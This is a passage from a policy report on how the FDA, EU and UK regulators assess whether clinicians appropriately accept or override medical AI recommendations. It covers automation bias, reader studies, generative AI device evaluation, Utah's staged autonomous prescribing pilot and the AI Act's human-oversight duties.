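| Sepsis alarm | Device | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision. |
| Risk of a future cardiovascular event, from routine data | Enforcement discretion | It gives one output, but the decision is not urgent. |
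| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent. |
| Ranked list of glaucoma treatments | Not a device if the clinician can review the basis | It offers options. |
| Drug-interaction notification | Not a device if the clinician can review the basis | It matches the patient's drugs to known interactions. |

Dropping the demand for several options probably weakens protection against over-reliance only slightly. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw a list of options to consider were no better at telling good advice from poor than those who saw one recommendation. The greater loss is evidence, because developers that rely on the new policy need not show the FDA how clinicians respond to their products. The policy also depends on a medical judgement that developers will often make themselves. One of the FDA's examples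 allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but a clinician may override such software because she thinks an alternative is likely.

### Independent review and automation bias

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. The FDA warns against overloading clinicians and suggests putting the most useful information first.

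The guidance gives an example of software that fails this test, a program that uses a radiologist's written findings and the patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because the clinician cannot see which data the program considered, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which factors most influenced the recommendation.

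To meet the criterion, software must let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation, but they might not do so. Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive, as happened in the skin-image experiments. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to show that their software meets the criterion. But if the software is exempt, the developer can sell it without submitting the results.

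Reviewing the basis for a recommendation takes time, so the FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion. It argues that automation bias increases when users have too little time to consider other information.

Cooley objects that the FDA supports this concern about time pressure with a single article from 2004, published by an aeronautics institute before smartphones were common. The firm adds that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. Cooley advises companies that want lighter regulation, but its criticism of the evidence is fair. One old aviation paper is weak evidence of how time pressure affects today's clinicians, and most of the medical experiments on automation bias did not vary the time available.

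The criticism weakens the FDA's citation more than its conclusion. Medical experiments have since shown that clinicians follow wrong advice, including radiologists who had already reached the right answer. The statute also requires that clinicians be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, which they cannot do in a few seconds even if they have no bias towards the software. But the FDA lacks evidence for which decisions are too urgent to allow that review. For example, a warning about a heart attack in the next 24 hours might leave a doctor several minutes to read the chart, which is longer than many doctors spend on a prescription.

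The FDA's guidance lists drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts among the software functions that are not devices if clinicians can review the basis for them. Overrides of these alerts are among the most studied, and in most studies clinicians override more than half of the alerts. A hospital can therefore install an alert system that its doctors will mostly dismiss, even if nobody outside the company has examined how many of its warnings matter.

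One argument for the exemption is that a doctor can read an interaction rule and check it against her patient's prescriptions, so she needs less help from a regulator to judge the advice. The FDA also recommends that the software link to a current, trusted source such as the drug's official labelling. However, the main problem with drug alerts has been that there are too many, which none of the four criteria addresses.

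### What a device submission can contain

Software that counts as a device usually needs marketing authorisation. Most AI products obtain 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A new type of product with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, while the riskiest products need full approval.

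Manufacturers must obey statutes and regulations, including any "special controls" that the FDA sets for a particular type of device. FDA guidance is advice, in which "should" indicates a recommendation, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way.

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI devices for comment. It covers the whole life of a product, as well as the design of the user interface. AMA's *The states are stepping up on health AI regulation* quotes a speaker who called it the first FDA guidance to recommend how companies should describe an AI product's intended use, validate its performance and communicate the results. Even a final version would only make recommendations.

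Five parts of a manufacturer's submission to the FDA are relevant to whether clinicians will override the AI. The manufacturer describes the intended user, since a mark on an X-ray may help an emergency doctor but distract a specialist. It explains the degree of automation, such as whether the software marks a scan for the radiologist or decides which scans she reads first. It may do human-factors testing, which checks whether users can operate the product safely. It writes labelling that states the product's limits. It may also run a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the AI.

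Human-factors testing is good at finding misunderstandings. A tester can show a radiologist a scan that the software has left unmarked and ask what the lack of marks means. If the software detects only one kind of bleed and she answers that the scan is clear, the manufacturer needs to change the display. The FDA's 2016 general guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If 10% of users would make a particular mistake, the chance of seeing it at least once among 15 people is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. For a mistake that 2% would make, the chance is only 26%. A test of this size is too small to measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

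A reader study measures clinician reliance more directly, but the average improvement it reports can hide how many new mistakes a product leads readers to make. Suppose two products each raise the number of correct readings from 750 to 800 out of 1,000. Readers correct 60 mistakes and make 10 new ones with the first product, but correct 200 and make 150 new ones with the second.

Researchers also usually include more diseased patients in these studies than a clinic would see, because otherwise they would need thousands of scans to test sensitivity. If half of the scans in a study showed a bleed, 98% of the flags from the detector described earlier would be correct, compared with 31% at the hospital where bleeds were rare. Radiologists who learn to trust the software during the study may trust it too much at that hospital, or may start dismissing flags once they notice how many are false.

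### A wrist-fracture detector

In 2018 the FDA granted De Novo classification to OsteoDetect, software from Imagen Technologies that marks possible fractures near the wrist on adults' X-rays. Its intended users include emergency and urgent care doctors and orthopaedic specialists. The FDA's decision summary reports a study in which 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software, and a separate test of the software alone on 1,000 images.

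| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without the software | 75% | 89% |
| Clinicians with the software | 80% | 91% |
| Software alone (separate test) | 92% | 90% |

The clinicians improved on both measures, which is the evidence the FDA wanted. The summary gives average accuracy, so it does not show how often clinicians gave up a correct answer because of a wrong mark, or kept a wrong answer despite a correct mark. But the figures allow a rough estimate of how often they overrode correct marks. If the software also marked 92 of every 100 fractures in the clinicians' study, and the clinicians reported 80, they must have overridden at least 12.

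On the same assumption, clinicians who accepted every answer would have found about 92% of fractures and lost about one percentage point of specificity. The clinicians seem to have under-relied on the software, much as the ear doctors did. The assumption may be wrong, because the two tests used different images and the clinicians' cases may have been harder. Running the software alone on the 200 cases and publishing how each clinician responded would have settled the question.

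The decision also created binding rules for later products of this type. The regulation, 21 CFR 892.2090, requires the manufacturer to show that the software improves clinicians' performance, using readers whose training and experience match those of the intended users. The labelling must describe how clinicians should read images with the software, what training they need, and when the software may fail. The regulation does not require manufacturers to count how often clinicians were right or wrong to override the software.

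Software that only moves suspected bleeds to the front of a radiologist's queue comes under another rule, 21 CFR 892.2080. Its manufacturer has to demonstrate effective triage, for example by showing that urgent scans reach a specialist sooner, but does not have to test whether radiologists agree with the flags. A radiologist who sees a scan at the top of her list still knows that the software flagged it as a possible bleed, and this may influence how she reads it.

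### What the review can observe

| Influence on override | Can the FDA observe it before sale? |
|---|---|
| Interface and wording | Yes. Testers can watch intended users work with the product. |
| Understanding of the output and its limits | Yes, through human-factors testing and a review of the labelling. |
| Accuracy with and without AI | Yes, on the cases in a reader study. |
| Right and wrong overrides | Only if the manufacturer records clinicians' answers and reports the two separately. |
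| Training | Partly. The FDA can read the training material but cannot tell whether a hospital will use it. |
| Local alert load | Largely not. It depends on the hospital's patients, its chosen threshold and its other alerts. |
| Liability and payment | Largely not. A reader in a study risks no lawsuit and earns nothing from a follow-up scan. |
| Habit and lost skill | Largely not. Most studies end before either can develop. |

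The FDA could learn more about right and wrong overrides from data that reader studies already collect. These studies record each clinician's answer with and without the software, and the manufacturer knows what the software advised, so reporting the two reliance ratios would take a few more lines of analysis. The ratios would still include some ordinary variation between readings, as in the ear study, but hospitals could compare them with their own records.

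Hospital conditions are harder to reproduce in a test before sale. In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how people interact with them, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association has argued that gaps remain in monitoring devices after hospitals deploy them. The problem is more pressing with generative AI because no set of test cases can cover everything a clinician might ask.

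### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper with 26 questions about how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The agency states on its web page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for evidence in future submissions. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. One trade publication wrongly called the paper draft guidance on the day it came out, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by a consultancy that helps companies obtain authorisation.

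The paper would rate the risk of each function on two scales. One is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event |
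| Gives information that directs action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Prepares a set of orders that a clinician must approve |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes a drug without a clinician's approval |

The risk depends on more than how independently the software works. In the paper's examples, the FDA regards prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. It is also considering a higher risk rating for software that produces laboratory results or measurements, because users often can't check them. To illustrate, a doctor can examine a patient and disagree with a suggested diagnosis, but she can hardly tell from the examination whether a potassium reading is wrong.

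Manufacturers would then test the finished product in two stages, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The first is benchmarking, a large set of tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten areas, three of which bear closely on override:

- In the area of calibration, the software would fail for showing false confidence on a disputed or outdated point.
- In communication, testers would look for coercive language and automation bias.
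- For software that carries out several steps by itself, they would check that it stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible.

Automation bias is hard to benchmark because it is a tendency in the person using the software. A test without users can only check for features likely to encourage it, such as an assured tone or a missing warning. Checking for these is useful, but it could miss other features that mislead people. In the skin-image experiments, written explanations made lay people less accurate when the AI was wrong, yet an examiner would probably have found those explanations clear and helpful.

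The second stage, which the paper calls clinical confirmation, could use any of five methods. Innolitics lists them in order of rigour, and they differ greatly in what they could reveal about clinicians overriding the AI.

| Method | What happens | What it could reveal about override |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software processes records of past patients. | Nothing direct, since no clinician responds to the output. |
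| Shadow deployment | It runs during real care, but clinicians do not see its output. | How often clinicians and software would disagree. |
| Standardised patients | Actors play patients in planned encounters. | How clinicians respond, if they take part and see the output. |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the output in real cases. | Whether the advice was right, but not whether the treating clinician would follow it. |
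| Prospective study | Patients receive care with the software, sometimes in a randomised trial. | Actual acceptances and overrides, if the researchers record them. |

Shadow deployment, in which the software runs but clinicians don't see its output, deserves more attention because it captures what clinicians decide without the advice. Hospital records usually lack this information once a product is in use. A manufacturer that ran a shadow period and then showed clinicians the output could estimate how many decisions the software changed, and in which direction. Penda Health did something similar when it hid AI warnings from half of its clinicians.

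For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how this standard would fit with legal liability. The standard would also be little help to clinicians deciding when to override the software, because software that matches the median clinician overall may be much better at recalling drug doses and much worse at noticing that a patient looks ill.

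### Monitoring after sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and check whether performance worsens as patients, data or the underlying model change. A language model's developer may update it without involving the device manufacturer, so a product could change after the FDA has reviewed it.

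Innolitics strongly favours trading premarket studies for monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software in one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells help with both kinds of evidence and says it has campaigned for such a policy since 2024. Its argument is still persuasive, particularly for override, because the effects of alert load, payment and habit only appear in real use.

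Patients are exposed to errors before reviewers find them. Suppose a product gives 10,000 recommendations a week and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, or about ten a week. Reviewers who check a random 200 each week would expect to find one dangerous recommendation every five weeks, by which time clinicians would have received about 50. How many of those harmed a patient would depend on how many clinicians overrode.

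The three forms of monitoring would not necessarily measure that. If reviewers see only the software's inputs and outputs, they can count its mistakes, but they also need the final order or diagnosis to tell how often clinicians caught them. Monitoring that included this could cover most of the influences missing from a premarket review, though reviewers would still need information from hospitals to connect a change in overrides with a new bonus scheme or a sharp increase in other alerts.

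### Competing responses

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published its article *GenAI*, and the commenters gave the agency conflicting advice.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, supports the two scales but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. Otherwise, it argues, two manufacturers could describe similar products differently, and companies might design around a category boundary instead of the actual risk. The Chamber also objects to testing for general "competency" and would prefer tests of specific tasks that show where a product is and isn't reliable. Such tests would help clinicians more than an overall grade, because a doctor deciding whether to override the software needs to know how it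 performs on the question in front of her.

The Chamber also wants the risk rating to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before it affects care. This is reasonable only to the extent that the reviewer catches mistakes. In the Pakistan trial, AI-trained physicians were qualified to review the advice, but their scores still fell when it contained errors. A manufacturer that wants credit for human review should have to show how many wrong outputs and how many correct ones its reviewers reject.

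Health care providers are wary of serving as that safeguard. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. In June it also adopted policies demanding transparency, audits and physician oversight wherever AI affects care or coverage (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026).

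Physicians want to keep the power to override AI recommendations without becoming the main protection against bad software. They can have both if manufacturers must prove that a product is safe with the clinicians who will use it, including busy ones, and cannot substitute a physician's signature for that proof.

Lawyers have mostly pointed out omissions in the FDA's discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the two scales relate to the FDA's existing device classes. The firm expects that formal policy could take months or years. After a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took several years to appear, and the FDA set policy through individual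 decisions in the meantime.

Few such decisions exist for generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way, but Innolitics describes a product, UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to converse with the patient, while a fixed protocol determines the medical advice and a clinician supervises. The two sources may differ on whether this counts as regulated use of generative AI, since the language model only handles the conversation. A clinician who overrode UpDoc's advice would be disagreeing with a protocol she can read, so the clearance offers little guidance for products in which the model chooses the treatment.

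### Staged supervision in Utah

Utah is letting AI prescribe to real patients and reducing physicians' supervision as cases accumulate. Becker's reported in October 2026 that a state-approved pilot allows an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

| Patients | Physician's role | Can the physician stop a wrong prescription? |
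|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | No, but the physician can correct it later |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | No, and most prescriptions go unchecked |

As the pilot proceeds, the same software would move from supervised to autonomous action on the FDA paper's scale of independence. Each stage provides evidence of how the software performs with real patients in ordinary use, which a reader study cannot provide. The low stakes also make the approach easier to defend than it would be for sepsis or stroke.

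The number of prescriptions reviewed is small, however. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If they find none in 500, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that physicians notice every error. But a physician who has approved 80 sound prescriptions in a row may approve the next one without much thought, and an override rate of zero would then look like proof that the AI no longer needs supervision.

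Utah could test for this by having a second physician prescribe for some of the same patients without seeing the AI's choice. Writing about autonomous prescribing in the state, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said patients must be able to trust that such technologies are "safe, effective and subject to meaningful oversight" (Henry, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). Before relaxing the approvals, the state could compare the two physicians' decisions to see whether they amounted to meaningful oversight.

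## How European and UK regulators assess clinician reliance

The European Union (EU) has no equivalent of the FDA for medical devices. The manufacturer compiles evidence that its product is safe and works, and for most diagnostic software an independent certifying organisation, called a notified body, examines that evidence. With a certificate from the notified body, the manufacturer can put a CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

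The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The AI Act will add duties on human oversight. A hypothetical product illustrates what the two laws require. It is software that marks possible lung nodules (small growths that may be cancer) on chest X-rays, and its intended users are radiologists and emergency doctors.

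### Which products a notified body examines

The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Notified bodies review software in classes IIa, IIb and III, so the nodule detector needs a certificate. Its manufacturer might argue for class IIa because a doctor makes the diagnosis, while the notified body might want a higher class because missing a cancer could be fatal.

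EU device law also covers drug alerts that the FDA does not regulate. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. However, the AI Act applies only to software that infers how to produce its output, so its oversight duties probably don't apply to an alert that follows a fixed rule.

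A notified body can certify a class IIa device without reading its whole file, because the rules require it to examine the technical documentation of at least one representative device in each category, not of every device, before issuing a certificate. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), the official guidance on combining the MDR and the AI Act, confirms that the same sampling applies to AI. If the manufacturer already sells similar X-ray software, the nodule detector could reach hospitals before anyone at the notified body has looked at how radiologists respond to it.

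Hospitals that build software for their own patients do not need a notified body to assess it, and the guidance lists such software as outside the AI Act's high-risk category for medical devices. A European hospital could develop its own sepsis model and use it on the wards without an outside review of whether nurses act on the right alerts.

### Use error and IEC 62366-1

The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error as far as possible. They have to consider the display, the place where people will use the device, and the users' knowledge, experience and training. An emergency doctor looking at an X-ray at 3 a.m. may need a different display from a radiologist who reads a hundred a day.

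Manufacturers must first try to remove a risk through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. For example, if the software often mistakes a nipple's shadow for a nodule, the manufacturer should try to correct the fault before writing a warning.

Most manufacturers follow IEC 62366-1, an international usability standard, for this work. They describe the intended users and settings, list the mistakes that could harm a patient, test early versions of the display and then test the finished product with representative users. The standard is voluntary, so a manufacturer may satisfy the MDR in another way.

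IEC 62366-1 defines use error broadly enough to include a failure to act, so it covers an emergency doctor who assumes an X-ray is normal because the AI did not mark it. It is less clear how to classify the error when a radiologist understands what a false mark indicates, looks at the shadow and wrongly agrees with the AI. The manufacturer could treat this as a mistake of clinical judgement, and the product would then pass its usability test even if radiologists often made that mistake.

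### Clinical evaluation and follow-up after sale

The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation, gathering and appraising clinical data to show that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. EU guidance on software divides this evaluation into three questions: whether the output relates to a real condition, whether the software calculates that output accurately, and whether users can obtain clinically relevant results from the software.

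A test on stored X-rays could supply much of this evidence for the nodule detector without any radiologist seeing its marks. But accuracy measured that way can mislead, as in the Seoul ear study, where the AI scored 95% alone and the doctors who used it scored 90%.

In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which includes the EU, the UK and the United States, published principles of good machine learning practice. One principle recommends assessing the human and the AI together instead of the model in isolation. To follow it, a manufacturer would need something like the reader studies common in the United States. The principles do not bind manufacturers, although a notified body may cite them when it asks for more evidence.

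Manufacturers also have to monitor a device after sale. They must have a plan for collecting further clinical data or justify not having one, and they must report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Union counts use error caused by a device's ergonomic features as an incident. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks.

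These rules depend on someone noticing the error. If a radiologist accepts a false mark from the AI and orders a CT scan that finds nothing, the hospital will probably treat it as an ordinary negative scan rather than a device incident. If she dismisses a correct mark, the cancer may not be found for a year or more, and the hospital may record only that a radiologist missed it.

### Human oversight under Article 14

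The AI Act deals with clinician reliance more directly. Article 14 requires providers, who for medical devices are the manufacturers, to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
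- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

*EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, suggests that manufacturers may need interfaces that let users understand an output and override it. Overriding the nodule detector is easy because the radiologist can delete a mark or leave it out of her report.

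It is harder to show that radiologists override the software when they should. Suppose all 15 radiologists in a usability test can find the button that deletes a mark. A reader study then shows radiologists 400 marks, of which 300 are correct and 100 are false:

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 255 | 45 | 300 |
| False marks | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The radiologists overrode 105 marks, 45 of them correct, so they were able to disagree with the software. They also accepted 40 false marks. If they had reported a nodule on 10 of those 40 X-rays when reading without the software, the software probably misled them on about 30. The usability test alone would not have shown any of these results.

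In its guidance, the Medical Device Coordination Group interprets the AI Act as requiring manufacturers to validate human oversight as well as accuracy. But the guidance does not specify a study design or an acceptable error rate, so a manufacturer might argue that a usability test is enough.

Article 14 also requires awareness of over-reliance but not of under-reliance. A manufacturer could respond with a prominent warning that the AI makes mistakes, which might lead radiologists to reject more of its correct marks as well as more of its false ones. The MDR partly compensates for this because it requires manufacturers to show clinical benefit, and a nodule detector that doctors ignore would do little for patients.

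Giving clinicians more power to override a system does not always make it safer. The guidance gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical robot, which should not allow human intervention at a critical moment if stopping would endanger the patient. This problem does not arise with a chest X-ray, because the radiologist can nearly always look at it again.

### The hospital's duties

The AI Act also places duties on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. For the nodule detector, this is normally the hospital, not the individual radiologist. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The hospital must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and report risks.

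Authority could be the hardest of these requirements to meet. A radiologist with a high productivity target, or with a manager who questions every disagreement with the AI, can delete a mark on the screen but may face consequences at work for doing so. A manufacturer cannot fix that in the software, so an inspector would have to look at the hospital's workload, targets and performance reviews.

Hospitals that control the system's automatic logs must also keep them for at least six months. That may be too short for judging overrides, which takes two to three years of follow-up in the German breast screening study. The Act does not specifically require medical logs to record the most useful fact, whether the clinician agreed with the output, so even logs kept for years might lack it.

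A separate duty on AI literacy became weaker in 2026. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). This change concerns general knowledge of AI, so the people who oversee a high-risk system will still need competence and training for that role.

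### When the AI Act's duties begin

Article 14 and the hospital's duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for high-risk AI in regulated products, but the amending regulation, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, delayed it by a year. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and the European Parliament's summary of the amendments both give the new date as 2 August 2028. The MDR's duties on use error, clinical evaluation and follow-up already apply.

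Some products will have longer to comply. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments also clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. A nodule detector that went on sale before August 2028 can generally stay outside the high-risk duties until its manufacturer significantly changes the design. As first adopted, the Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals.

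The delay gives standards bodies time to work out what compliance means. A manufacturer that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the standards bodies had published only one such standard for the AI Act by October 2026, on quality management. Manufacturers still have no harmonised standard on human oversight, so notified bodies may disagree about how much evidence Article 14 requires.

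The official guidance, published in June 2025, is not legally binding and predates the new timetable, but its main conclusion that the MDR and the AI Act apply together still holds. The manufacturer can combine the paperwork in one technical file, and the AI Act does not change the device's class under the MDR. For AI devices, a notified body's involvement also generally makes the system high-risk under the AI Act.

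That arrangement could change before August 2028. The amending regulation lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by making the device rules the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

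Supporters see the reform as a way to cut duplication. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports in *Medical devices* that an evaluation of the current device rules found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. The industry association MedTech Europe says that during the negotiations over the 2026 amendments, Parliament had already favoured moving the AI requirements into device law, while the Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements.

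Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the device reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money as notified bodies, so they have an interest in more checks. The concern is still reasonable if the rules for medical AI drop the duty to address automation bias without an equivalent replacement. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on a final text.

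### What a reviewer could request for the chest X-ray software

Under the MDR, a notified body may ask for further tests or evidence if it needs them to judge whether a device complies. A reviewer of the nodule detector could therefore request more than the standard file contains, but would have to tie the request to a legal requirement. In the table, an item is "required" if it is legally mandatory, "recommended" if a voluntary standard or principle supports it, and "possible" if a reviewer could ask for it but no rule specifically calls for it.

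| Evidence | Status | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of foreseeable use errors | Required now | Whether the manufacturer considered doctors who misread a mark or treat an unmarked X-ray as clear |
| Instructions that state the software's limits | Required now | Whether doctors can learn where it fails |
| Clinical evaluation | Required now | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks |
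| Plan for follow-up after sale | Required now, though the manufacturer may justify omitting clinical follow-up | How the manufacturer will look for problems in hospitals |
| Usability test following IEC 62366-1 | Recommended | Whether radiologists and emergency doctors understand the display |
| Doctors' accuracy with and without the software | Recommended | Whether the doctor and the AI do better together |
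| Means to disregard or override a mark, and measures against automation bias | Required from 2 August 2028 on the present timetable | Whether the design permits oversight |
| Automatic event logs | Required from the same date | What the software did and when |
| Right and wrong overrides, counted separately | Possible | Whether doctors can tell correct marks from false ones |
| Results on X-rays with deliberately false or missing marks | Possible | How often doctors follow an error |
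| Overrides at each hospital after sale, with a sample of accepted marks | Possible | Whether reliance changes with workload and experience |

The three "possible" items measure reliance most directly. The first would take little extra work if the manufacturer had already run a reader study. The last would take more, because someone has to establish which patients had a nodule. A reviewer could reasonably ask for this last item if the manufacturer's safety case assumes that radiologists will catch the false marks.

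The reviewer should also ask for separate results for emergency doctors. If radiologists reject 60% of false marks and emergency doctors reject 20%, an average of 40% describes neither group. The software might then need a different display or a narrower intended use.

### The UK's route

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 that are based on older EU directives. These regulations can place diagnostic software in the lowest class, where the manufacturer certifies the product itself. For higher classes, a UK approved body assesses the product, as a notified body does in the EU, and the product then carries a UKCA mark.

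Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices under transitional rules, and the MHRA has proposed accepting them indefinitely. A British hospital could therefore buy the nodule detector on the basis of its EU certificate. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, so a manufacturer selling only there has no duty under Article 14, but since June 2025 it has had stricter duties to monitor its devices after sale. When NHS organisations in England introduce health software, a clinical safety standard, DCB0160, requires them to identify hazards and manage the risks. Over-reliance on the nodule detector could be one of those hazards. The standard covers health software in general and does not require hospitals to count right and wrong overrides.

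The MHRA has used its AI Airlock programme to explore how its rules should apply to AI. There, companies, the regulator and the NHS work through regulatory problems with real products. The first group of products, announced in December 2024, included Philips software that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a service for monitoring AI in hospitals from the company Newton's Tree.

The Philips product shows how oversight can fail without a visible override. A radiologist may sign a fluent summary that leaves out one of her own findings, and the record will show only her signature. Trials with a few products can help regulators identify such problems and decide what evidence to ask for, but they are too small to establish how often radiologists miss these omissions in daily work.

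In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework. The commission's call for evidence opened that December and covered whether the present rules are adequate, how to keep patients safe as AI systems change, and how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals. The division of responsibility matters for overrides because no single party holds all the evidence. A manufacturer can measure how radiologists respond to false marks in a study, but only the hospital knows whether they have time to check each mark on a busy shift.
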